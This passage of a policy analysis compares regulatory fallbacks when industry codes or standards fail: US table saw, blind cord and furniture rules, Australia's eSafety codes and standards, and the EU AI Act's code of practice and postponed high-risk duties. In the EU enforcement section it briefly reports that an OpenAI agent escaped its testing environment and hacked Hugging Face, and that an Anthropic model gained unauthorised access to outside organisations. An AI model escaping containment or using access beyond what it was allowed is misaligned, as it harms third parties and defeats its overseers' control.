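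They objected first to the cost. CPSC expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more. It estimated that redesigning each model would cost $100,000 to $700,000, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CPSC seeks comments on its proposed safety standard addressing blade contact injuries* (2023). The office, which represents small firms within the federal government, warned in its *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024) that most or all small saw manufacturers would leave the market. Many woodworkers also wanted to decide for themselves whether the protection was worth the price.

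The other objection was that the rule would hand SawStop a monopoly. Gass had more than 100 patents on the technology by 2016, and CPSC's *COPF Letter to TTS and SawStop* notes that the agency had no record of a commitment to license such patents to competitors on fair terms. Bosch had sold a saw with its own system until January 2017, when a federal trade body found that the saw infringed two SawStop patents and banned imports. CPSC had no power to license patents or control prices. By 2023 two of SawStop's patents had expired and a third company, Felder, had developed a different system, but only for a saw that cost more than $25,000. CPSC proposed to give manufacturers three years to comply, partly to let them develop alternatives.

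CPSC issued this revised proposal in November 2023, after a 3–1 vote. The agency estimated that the rule would prevent or lessen 49,176 injuries a year and that its benefits would exceed its costs by $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. The law gives CPSC 60 days after a proposal to adopt or withdraw it, but the agency can extend that deadline for good cause.

On 20 August 2025, CPSC, under new leadership, announced that it would drop the proposed rule. Its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* says rules that "impose unnecessary costs, restrict consumer choice, or reduce competition" were no longer priorities. Consumer advocates quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws* called the decision "politics and cruelty". CPSC formally withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025, more than 22 years after the petition, and any further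 attempt must start with a new proposal, according to the Federal Register (2025).

The withdrawal notice contains no finding that blade guards had become adequate. CPSC had gathered a good deal of evidence that they were not, but it took so long that the commissioners who wanted the rule lost control of the agency before they could issue it.

### The window-cord ruling

CPSC did finish a rule on window blinds, whose cords can strangle young children. The agency had counted at least 209 deaths and near-misses between 2009 and 2021. The Window Covering Manufacturers Association (WCMA) had published a voluntary standard in 1996, and the 2018 version removed hazardous cords from ready-made products but not from custom ones, which made up 44% of units sold. In November 2022 CPSC voted unanimously to extend similar limits to custom products within 180 days.

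The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule on 12 September 2023. Judge Pan (2023), in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, gave three reasons:

- CPSC had based its estimate of the benefits on injury reports that it did not publish. WCMA had obtained only about a third of them, heavily redacted, through freedom-of-information requests.
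- CPSC had estimated the costs from average prices that came almost entirely from ready-made products, although custom ones are dearer and can cost $5,000 each.
- CPSC had accepted one manufacturer's view that 180 days was enough time. At least 401 industry commenters disagreed, and CPSC's own staff had recommended one or two years.

The court nevertheless upheld the finding that the voluntary standard was inadequate. Even WCMA's 2022 revision allowed loops or lengths of cord that could strangle a child, and the court let CPSC aim to eliminate the risk rather than just reduce it. CPSC lost because of mistakes that a more careful agency could have avoided, even though it had proved that the industry had failed. The burden is heavy but can be met, as it was in *Magnetsafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025), where the Tenth Circuit upheld CPSC's rule on small, powerful magnets.

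### How an industry can restart the clock

WCMA revised its standard seven times between 1996 and 2022, or about once every four years. The Consumer Federation of America and other safety groups took part in the process in 2010, 2012, 2017 and 2021, and petitioned CPSC for a mandatory standard in 2014 (Consumer Federation of America, 2022). WCMA presented another revision in January 2022, the same month CPSC proposed its rule. WCMA approved the revision that August, but manufacturers did not have to follow it until June 2024.

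Each time an industry revises its voluntary standard, CPSC must judge the new version using injuries from products made under earlier ones. The law counts a standard as existing once the industry body gives it final approval, even if it takes effect much later, so the new version has no safety record yet. WCMA objected in 2022 that CPSC's data did not include the blinds' age, and that CPSC therefore could not tell whether the latest standard worked.

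New data arrive slowly because people keep blinds and saws for years. UL's blade-guard requirement took effect in 2010, manufacturers stopped making saws with the old guards around 2015, and CPSC's staff were still updating their analysis of the trend in 2019. An industry that revises its standard every four years, even in good faith, could keep an agency permanently short of good data. CPSC bears the burden of proof, so the products stay on sale in the meantime.

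Congress limited this problem in 1990 by requiring CPSC to defer only to a standard that exists, so a promise to write one is no longer enough. The 2023 ruling also helped, by holding that CPSC did not have to assess WCMA's unfinished draft in its proposal and could infer from a product's design that a cord would remain dangerous. Inferring danger from design works less well for saws, because the value of a guard depends on whether people leave it on.

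### Furniture: Congress sets the test

Congress can also spare CPSC this burden for a single product. Chests of drawers can tip over onto children who climb them, and CPSC (2023) reported 234 known deaths from falling clothing furniture. The agency published its own rule in November 2022. On 29 December the president signed the STURDY Act, which required an adequate standard to include tests that simulated carpeted floors, full drawers, several drawers open at once, and the weight of children up to 60 pounds.

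If ASTM or a similar body published such a standard within 60 days of the Act, CPSC would have to make it binding within 90 days of accepting it. Otherwise, CPSC would have to issue its own rule by the end of 2023. The industry could not delay the rule by promising another revision.

ASTM approved a new standard on 1 February 2023, 34 days after the Act became law. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2023) records that a furniture trade association and Parents Against Tip-overs, a group of bereaved and concerned parents, jointly asked the agency to adopt it. CPSC voted 3 to 1 in April to do so. Commissioner Richard Trumka called the decision a "grave error" that increased the danger to children. The standard became mandatory on 1 September, eight months after the Act.

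This was quick partly because CPSC's staff had already worked on the problem with companies and consumer groups for more than five years. The agency's own rule, which the ASTM standard replaced, would have taken effect in May. The Act may therefore have delayed protection by about three months, in exchange for a rule that much of the industry supported.

### The case for deference

Ready-made blinds show how a voluntary standard can work. Without a federal rule, the 2018 version removed hazardous cords from more than half of the units sold. CPSC (2022) treated certain cord hazards as "adequately addressed" by the standard. WCMA maintains in *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule* that its members consider compliance mandatory and that the standard has significantly reduced incidents. The size of any reduction is hard to check because CPSC could not tell whether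 the blind was ready-made or custom in 123 of its 209 cases.

Voluntary standards can also be cheaper and easier to update. Companies do much of the drafting, and their knowledge of their own costs and products might have prevented CPSC's mistake over the price of custom blinds. CPSC must repeat the statutory procedure to make a material change to a binding rule, whereas WCMA can revise its standard whenever its members agree. The furniture rule combines the two approaches. Its mandatory text is the latest ASTM version that CPSC has accepted, according to CPSC's *Clothing Storage Units*.

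Deference also protects companies from a competitor that wants to turn its own invention into a legal requirement. The SawStop petition could be suspected of this, even though the technology would have prevented finger amputations. CPSC also does not have to assume that companies comply, because the statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires it to monitor whether they follow the standards it relies on.

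These advantages depend on companies being willing to adopt an effective standard. Manufacturers of ready-made blinds already had cordless designs they could use, but most manufacturers of saws would have had to redesign their cheapest products and perhaps pay a competitor for the right to do so.

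## Australia's online safety codes: rejected drafts replaced by government standards

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, the industry has to satisfy the regulator, whereas CPSC must prove that an industry's standard is inadequate before it can write a rule. Trade associations draft codes for internet companies, and the eSafety Commissioner registers a code only if she considers it good enough. If she doesn't, she can write a binding standard herself. Julie Inman Grant was the commissioner for both rounds of codes, and her office is known as eSafety.

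### The procedure

The Act divides the online industry into eight sections: social media, messaging, websites and apps, search engines, app stores, hosting, internet access and equipment. The messaging section also includes email, dating services and online games, and the websites section includes file and photo storage.

The commissioner first sends the trade associations for a section of the industry a notice listing the subjects a code must cover and its due date. The associations draft the code, consult the public and ask her to register it. She can register it only if it provides "appropriate community safeguards" for each matter it covers that is of substantial relevance to the community. According to eSafety's *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023), she judged the first drafts partly by what companies already did, what technology was available and how other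 countries approached the problem.

If the industry associations produce no code, or the eSafety Commissioner refuses the one they produce, she may write an industry standard. According to eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024), she must be satisfied that the standard is necessary or convenient to provide appropriate safeguards or to regulate that section of the industry adequately, and she must consult the public. Parliament can disallow the standard.

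Codes and standards both bind companies, including foreign ones that serve people in Australia, and eSafety enforces both. In 2023 the maximum penalty for a continuing breach was nearly A$700,000 a day. Unlike FINRA or NERC, the industry associations do not enforce the codes against their members, so they can fail only by writing no code or a weak one.

### The first round

The first codes covered material that Australia's classification scheme would ban outright, such as child sexual abuse images, terrorist propaganda and depictions of extreme violence. Six associations formed a steering group and submitted codes for all eight sections.

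| Date | Step | Months from the request |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2022 | Commissioner requests codes by 9 September, later extended to 18 November | 0 |
| 18 November 2022 | Associations submit their drafts | 7 |
| 9 February 2023 | Commissioner tells them the drafts are unlikely to pass | 10 |
| 31 March 2023 | Associations submit revised drafts | 12 |
| 31 May 2023 | Commissioner accepts five codes, refuses two and postpones one | 14 |
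| September 2023 | Commissioner registers a redrafted search code | 17 |
| December 2023 | The first five codes take effect | 20 |
| 21 June 2024 | Commissioner registers two standards | 26 |
| 22 December 2024 | The standards take effect | 32 |

In February 2023 the commissioner explained her objections to each draft in detail and warned that she intended to write a standard for any section whose code she refused. The associations made what she later called "significant amendments", and she accepted the codes for social media, internet access, app stores, hosting and equipment. Communications Alliance (2023), one of the six associations, welcomed her decision as recognition of the "substantial safeguards" in the codes.

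### Stored files and private messages

The dispute over the two refused codes was mostly about "known" material, meaning images, videos and other files that a recognised organisation has already verified as child sexual abuse or terrorist content. The organisation converts each file into a digital fingerprint called a hash. A company can then compare the hashes of its users' files with the organisation's list of hashes and find copies without anyone looking at the other files.

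eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for the websites code identifies three gaps, all of which concerned storage services such as iCloud, Google Drive and OneDrive. The code did not require these services:

- to detect and remove known child sexual abuse or terrorist material;
- to invest in ways of disrupting and deterring such material, including new images that nobody had hashed yet;
- to enforce their own rules if they considered themselves unable to review what users had reported.

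The associations had accepted a duty to detect known child abuse material for the highest-risk websites but refused to extend it to storage "due to privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings". eSafety answered that hash matching does not review the content of files and that some major storage services already used it. Offenders also share log-in details, which turns a private storage account into a means of distribution. eSafety also feared that, under the exemption for services that could not review reports, companies would judge what they could do by their existing systems and never redesign them.

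The first draft of the messaging code required only very large, high-risk services to look for known child abuse material. It exempted encrypted services and "closed" ones such as email. In her February letter, the commissioner pointed out that the draft fell short of voluntary principles that Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others had endorsed since 2020. She refused the revised code because it still did not require email services or some partly encrypted messaging services to detect and flag such material. eSafety called these and other basic requirements "non-negotiable".

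### The search code

The associations submitted their draft search code twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Within months, the largest search companies announced that they would add generative AI to their products, which the draft did not address. Search engines would now write answers as well as find existing pages, and people might misuse them to create abuse images or propaganda.

On 31 May 2023 the commissioner postponed her decision on the search engine code and asked for a new draft within four weeks. The associations delivered one on 6 July and, after more comments from eSafety, another on 14 August. On 8 September she decided to register that version. In eSafety's *Search engine code gets green light with new AI protections*, she said that the growth of generative AI had "caught the whole world off guard".

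eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for the search code describes the changes. The code now defines search to include any feature that uses AI. Companies must take appropriate steps to keep child sexual abuse material out of AI-written answers, and make clear when a user is dealing with an AI feature. Before they add a feature that significantly increases risk, they must review that risk and take reasonable steps to reduce it.

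Redrafting the code took a little over three months, while the commissioner took almost 13 months to write the two standards. Sending back the draft worked because the companies were willing to cooperate and the AI features arrived before she had registered the code. If the features had arrived a few months later, the old version would already have been binding.

### How the standards apply to AI

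eSafety's standard for websites and apps, the *Designated Internet Services Industry Standard* (2024), covers AI companies in three ways, with very different requirements for each.

The strictest requirements apply to services that let users generate material and could produce pornography or content that Australia bans. Their providers must detect and remove known child abuse and terrorist material, which may mean checking what users upload as well as what the model produces. They must also employ enough skilled staff to comply. A service falls outside this category if its safeguards make the risk of such output "immaterial", which gives companies a good reason to build them in. Providers assess this risk themselves at first, but must notify eSafety of a change that makes such output significantly more likely.

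Sites that distribute models have lighter duties. If a site lets users upload models, its terms must require those users to have taken appropriate steps to minimise the risk that the models will generate child sexual exploitation or terrorist material. A site that learns of such misuse must act, for example by limiting access to the model. The draft standard would have made sites report how many of their models could foreseeably be misused in this way. Sites objected that they could not identify these models. According to eSafety's *Post consultation changes to the Designated Internet Services Standard* (2024), sites now have to count only models they have found in breach of their terms.

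Developers that supply models for other businesses to build into their own products have the lightest duties. The standard places them in its lowest risk tier, and eSafety removed the duties specific to them after the consultation, partly to limit the burden on model developers while the government considered broader regulation of AI. A frontier developer could therefore have substantial duties for its public chatbot but very few for the same model when it sells access to companies.

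### Companion chatbots and the second round

In July 2024 the commissioner requested a second set of codes, this time to protect children from pornography and other material that is legal for adults. The drafts were due on 19 December 2024, but she granted the associations several extensions.

There were nine codes, because social media now had separate codes for its core and messaging features. The eSafety Commissioner initially registered only three, for search, hosting and internet access. She held back the others partly because of the rise of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or romantic partner. She wanted companies to prevent their chatbots from having sexual conversations with children, and eSafety quoted her saying she would "move to developing mandatory standards" if the codes were not good enough. The associations had already indicated they would make some of the changes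 she wanted. She registered the other six on 9 September 2025, and they took effect on 9 March 2026, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards*.

Under these codes, companies must keep companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with children or encouraging them to harm themselves. If a chatbot can produce such material, its provider must check users' ages.

The commissioner did not have to write a standard in the second round. The associations may have been more willing to compromise because they had seen her carry out the same threat a year earlier. The new demands may also have been easier to accept, since few companies would want to defend sexual conversations between chatbots and children.

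### Enforcement so far

Some early enforcement involved generative AI, and two companies changed their conduct without a court case. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a British company that ran "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, because it had no safeguards against making such images of children. The company blocked Australian users that November. After eSafety raised concerns with Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing AI models, the site changed its terms to require people who upload models to take steps to reduce the risk of misuse.

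When the last of the second-round codes took effect, eSafety promised to act against "systemic non-compliance". It accepts complaints from the public about possible breaches but does not settle individual disputes. In October 2026 it warned that some major technology companies were still not doing enough to keep children safe and threatened further penalties, according to The Queenslander's *Online gaming giants told to lift safety standards* (2026).

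### Why two sections let the deadline pass

The Australian design avoids two weaknesses of the earlier cases. The commissioner had to rule on a draft that arrived by a fixed date, whereas TSA never had to decide whether its pipeline guidelines had failed. She could also replace a bad draft, while FERC can only send a bad standard back. The European Union has a similar power over an inadequate code for AI models.

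The response lag was about 16 months, from the letter of February 2023 to the registration of the standards. Judging the drafts took less than four months, and making the rules took the rest. The companies then had six more months to prepare. The lag was about a third as long as the carmakers', but it is measured only from the first finding that a draft was inadequate. Offenders had been using storage and messaging services to share abuse images long before anyone asked for a code.

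The threat of a standard was highly credible, but it did not produce an acceptable code for messaging or storage. One possible reason follows from the simple model in the carmakers' case. The commissioner had announced in writing what she would do, so p was close to 1. But the standard was likely to require roughly what she wanted in the code, so it would cost companies about as much, and it would come later. Companies that expected this had nothing to gain by agreeing to the code. For example, if compliance costs 100 either way and the standard arrives a year after the code, at 5% interest the standard costs about 95 in today's money.

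The storage and messaging companies gained a year, since the five accepted codes took effect in December 2023 and the standards in December 2024. The standards also contained more exceptions than the commissioner's first drafts. The companies may have had other motives. Their stated objection was privacy, and some may have preferred being ordered by the government to scan files to volunteering to do so.

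A fallback would create a stronger incentive if the standard were clearly stricter than an acceptable code, or if it took effect on the date the code would have, but the Act does not guarantee either.

### Privacy and encryption

When the commissioner published the draft standards in November 2023, critics objected that they would make companies search private messages and files. The hardest problem was end-to-end encryption, because only the sender and recipient can read the messages, so a company cannot compare them with a list of hashes on its own servers. It would have to weaken the encryption or check files on users' devices, and either change could help hackers or a future government that wanted to search for other material.

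The commissioner replied that hash matching does not require companies to monitor the content of private communications. She told iTnews that PhotoDNA, a widely used matching tool, has a false positive rate of one in 50 billion (*eSafety lays out industry standards enforcing online message and file scans*). At that rate, a service that checked a billion images a day would wrongly flag about one every 50 days.

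This answer works well for known images but less well for new ones, which have no hash to match. To detect those, companies have to use software that estimates whether an image shows abuse, which is more likely to make mistakes. eSafety acknowledged in May 2023 that in many cases nobody had yet tested and deployed such tools effectively at scale.

eSafety received 51 written submissions on the two drafts and changed the text. A company does not have to use a detection system if that is not technically feasible or reasonably practicable. Nor does it have to build a systemic weakness into its service, create a new way to decrypt messages or make its encryption less effective. It must take "appropriate alternative action" instead. eSafety argues that companies can therefore protect both privacy and children. The exception does settle the question of weakening encryption, but it leaves open how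 much abuse material on encrypted services the alternative action will catch.

### The associations and the commissioner

Another objection is that the industry should not write the first draft of its own rules, because that draft determines what is debated. The public also sent comments on the draft to the industry associations rather than to eSafety. The messaging draft supports the objection, since it required less of some companies than they had already promised voluntarily. eSafety has replied that Parliament intended industry bodies to write the codes.

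However, companies also influenced the text when the government wrote it. eSafety relaxed several duties for AI developers and model-sharing sites after they objected that the duties were disproportionate or impossible to meet. The advantage of a government draft was that eSafety had to publish it, consult on it and explain each change.

The commissioner also has a great deal of power for one official. She requests the codes, decides whether they are adequate, writes the replacements and enforces the result. A cautious commissioner could have registered the same drafts, because the outcome depends on what the commissioner considers "appropriate". But someone has to make that judgment, and she published her reasons for each refusal.

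Parliament had until 18 November 2024 to strike down the two standards, as eSafety's *New world-first standards set new rules* reported, and it left both in place. Parliament also held an inquiry into the second-round search code. The commissioner had already registered that code by September 2025, the date of eSafety's *Submission to inquiry into the Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code*.

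### A duty of care in place of codes

Australia has since decided to move away from this design. In April 2026 the government responded to an independent review of the Act, and in September it published a draft bill, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*. Under the bill's "digital duty of care", companies would have a general legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm, whether or not a code covered the subject. The bill included a schedule to repeal the industry codes and standards. The government's impact analysis, *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (Office of Impact Analysis), described this as an eventual replacement after a transition period, partly because companies worried about having to comply with both systems.

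The opposition argued that the draft gave the communications minister too much power over lawful speech (Liberal Party, *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form*). The law firm Mallesons also raised a possible chilling effect on free expression (*Digital duty of care*, 2026).

Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026. Companies must assess their risks in writing every year and could face fines in the billions of dollars (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). The law also covers AI chatbots. The lower house added an amendment to protect children from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence, though Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that it does not ban children from using them.

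A general duty avoids the delay that the search code exposed, because a company has to consider the risks of a new product before anyone has written a rule about it. But it also leaves companies less certain about what the law requires. A storage company can check the 2024 standard to see whether it must search for known images, but under a general duty it may have to wait for guidance or a court ruling to find out whether it has done enough.

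## The EU AI Act: what happens when codes and standards are late or inadequate

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, combines general duties with more detailed guidance. Articles 53 and 55 impose duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to fulfil them. Technical standards are meant to serve the same purpose for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act gives the European Commission fallback powers in case the code or the standards are late or inadequate. The code was finished just before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply, but the standards were late, and legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

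### The two fallback clauses

The deadline for the code was 2 May 2025, but missing it had no direct consequence. Article 56 allowed the Commission to set "common rules" for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55, through implementing acts, if the code could not "be finalised" by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office assessed the finished text and judged it "not adequate". An implementing act is a binding measure that the Commission adopts under an existing law. It needs the backing of a committee of member states' representatives, but it does not require Parliament and the Council to pass a new law, which was necessary for the carmakers.

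Article 41 covers technical standards. According to the European Commission's *Article 41*, the Commission must first have asked a European standardisation organisation to draft a standard. One of four problems must then have occurred:

- no organisation took on the work, or in the Act's words "the request has not been accepted by any of the European standardisation organisations";
- the standards are late, meaning that they "are not delivered within the deadline";
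- the standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns";
- the standards "do not comply with the request".

Another condition is that the EU's Official Journal does not already list a reference to a suitable standard and that "no such reference is expected to be published within a reasonable period". If all the conditions are met, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself, but it must consult an advisory forum and win the same kind of committee vote as under Article 56.

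A company that follows the common specifications is legally presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. It may use another method if it can show that the result is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal the specifications once the Official Journal lists a standard on the same subject.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so under both articles the Commission decides whether the trigger has been met and holds the fallback power. The word "may" lets it do nothing even when the conditions are clearly met.

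### Who wrote the code, and who signed it

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In Australia, by contrast, trade associations did the drafting. A failure to finish the European code would therefore have been the failure of a process that the Commission's own AI Office had organised, rather than inaction by an industry body.

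| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | Deadline for the code |
| 10 July 2025 | Commission publishes the final code |
| 1 August 2025 | Commission and AI Board find the code adequate |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin; Commission could have imposed common rules if the code had been unfinished |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the duties for new models |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission can enforce them for models already on the market in August 2025 |

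The code was ten weeks late, but it came out 23 days before the fallback deadline. Technology companies and other businesses had asked for the Act itself to be delayed, but the Commission refused, as Digital Watch's *EU confirms AI Act rollout and releases GPAI Code of Practice* reported. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* records that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate one day before the duties began.

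Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Meta, which did not sign, must still obey Articles 53 and 55 but has to show its compliance in some other way.

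The Act originally let the Commission approve a code by implementing act, giving it "general validity" throughout the EU. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) removed this option in July 2026, on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect" and, unlike harmonised standards, create no presumption of compliance. It kept the Commission's power to impose common rules.

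### What the safety chapter requires

Ten of the code's twelve commitments are in the safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

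A company that signs the chapter must write a framework for managing these risks. For each model, the company must identify the risks, test the model and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also protect the model from theft, report its findings to the AI Office, and track and report serious incidents.

One commitment covers responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The people in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company must promote a "healthy risk culture". The Commission published the report, which includes a detailed checklist, more than 15 months after the code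 because companies needed clarification on how to divide the roles.

Each AI developer decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable. Chemical companies in Responsible Care also set their own targets, but they faced no outside check comparable to the AI Office, which can demand developers' documents and test their models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, companies had duties that the Commission could not enforce. Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a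 company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office expected companies to have either signed the code or met the content of its three chapters in another way. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that a company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

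Two incidents that summer made the questions more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had signed the code. They volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews.

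On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. But so far the Commission has relied on requests for information, the mildest of its powers.

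It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law applies to a model that escapes during testing. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times investigation which found that the Act generally exempts tests before a model's release. The common rules that Article 56 provides as a fallback could not close such a gap, because they can only spell out the duties in Articles 53 and 55. If those duties do not extend to a test, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.

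The AI Office is also understaffed. Its AI safety unit had only about 40 staff in the autumn of 2026, according to the same investigation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

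### Late standards and postponed duties

The rules for high-risk systems depend on technical standards developed by two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC. Experts from companies do much of the work. The Commission asked for the standards by the end of April 2025. In mid-2025, CEN and CENELEC were aiming for the end of that year, according to JD Supra's *Standardization for Compliance in the European Union’s AI Act*.

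In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The two institutions' presidents signed it on 8 July, less than four weeks before the first of these duties would have begun.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
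| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus cites "the delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" as one reason for the postponement. The Commission therefore had no common specifications ready either. It had a power designed for late standards but chose to ask legislators for more time.

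One reason may be that the power came too late to be useful. Article 41 applied only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 41*. The first high-risk duties were due to begin the same day, and companies would have needed the specifications well before then to redesign and test their products. The advisory forum that the Commission must consult was not ready either. It elected its chairs and adopted its rules of procedure only in November 2026, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

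Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the Commission should also take into account whether a standard is late because it is technically complex before it considers writing specifications, according to Springlex. This discourages haste, which is sensible, since the Commission would face the same technical difficulties with fewer specialists. But complexity is also the most likely reason for a standard to be late, so the recital weakens the fallback in the cases where the Commission is most likely to need it.

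Late standards were one cause, but many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules, and the New York Times investigation found that fears about Europe's competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. Common specifications would not have addressed either problem.

### How a late standard weakens the law

The Act sets out in general terms what a high-risk system must achieve, such as an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. A standard turns these requirements into tests that engineers can run, and a company whose system passes them is presumed to comply. Without a standard, each company must interpret the requirements itself and risk a regulator disagreeing. This makes compliance more expensive and makes it harder for legislators to insist on the original deadline.

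This gives the companies involved in standard-setting a reason not to hurry. If a missing standard leads to a postponement, a company that expects the duties to be costly gains from every month of delay. The difficulty of the subject and the short original timetable are enough to explain the lateness without deliberate obstruction, but the incentive still exists, and the Omnibus has now shown that delay can benefit companies.

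The Commission's proposal would have strengthened this incentive by making the new start date depend on whether the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for the first group of systems. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so standard-setters cannot postpone the duties by finishing late, although legislators could amend the Act again.

The postponement also means that more systems will be exempt after the duties begin, because high-risk systems already on the market by then do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus confirms that a company may keep selling new units of the same model. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the rules, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to meet them from the start. Developers who update their software often may soon lose the exemption, which gives them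 a reason to avoid updates that count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The first high-risk requirements will bind companies about 31 months after the standards missed their April 2025 deadline, and those for AI in regulated products will follow about 39 months after it. The response lag in the carmakers' case was 46 months, but the Commission had to start from nothing there, whereas the AI Act was already law when the standards failed to arrive.

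The rules for general-purpose models show that legislators could have accepted a late code or standard without postponing the duties. Articles 53 and 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025, as planned, and companies would have had to obey them even without a code. This was easier because the Commission could not impose fines for another year, which gave companies time to adapt to the code and the Commission time to prepare for enforcement. The rules for high-risk systems had no such interval between the start of the duties and enforcement.

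### Did the threat of common rules strengthen the code?

Supporters can describe the code as binding law with industry input. Companies helped to shape the details, but unlike American electricity companies, they could not vote down a draft, and refusing to sign does not release them from the Act. The information requests of August 2026 support this view, because the AI Office expected equivalent measures from companies that had not signed. Industry lobbying had evidently not removed everything companies disliked, since the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, complained that the final code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025).

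Critics think the drafters conceded too much to get a code that companies would sign. In March 2025 the third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks companies had to assess to those they could choose to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected that this weakened the law.

The threat of common rules can make companies less willing to accept a strict code, rather than more willing as it should have, if the rules would be slow to arrive, because the Commission also loses if the code fails. Suppose a code with a strength of 60 is available now, while the Commission's own rules would have a strength of 80 but take a year to write. Over three years, the code provides 3 × 60 = 180 units of protection and the rules provide 2 × 80 = 160, so the Commission does better by accepting the code. If companies know this, they can hold out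 for a weaker code, down to a strength of about 53.

This example probably exaggerates their leverage. The general duties applied with or without a code, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It could have spent the preceding year writing common rules and lost less protection than the example implies. The change to the third draft is consistent with the critics' account, but fear of a failed code may not have caused it. The drafters also had to keep the code within the limits of the Act, and companies were lobbying against strict rules of any kind.

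When the Commission found the code adequate, it passed up the chance to write common rules that would have bound Meta as well as the signatories. But Article 56 requires it to keep evaluating whether the code achieves its objectives, and sets no deadline for finding the code inadequate. The Commission could arguably reverse its finding and write common rules if the summer's incidents reveal a weakness in the safety chapter.

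## The 2026 White House accord with six AI companies

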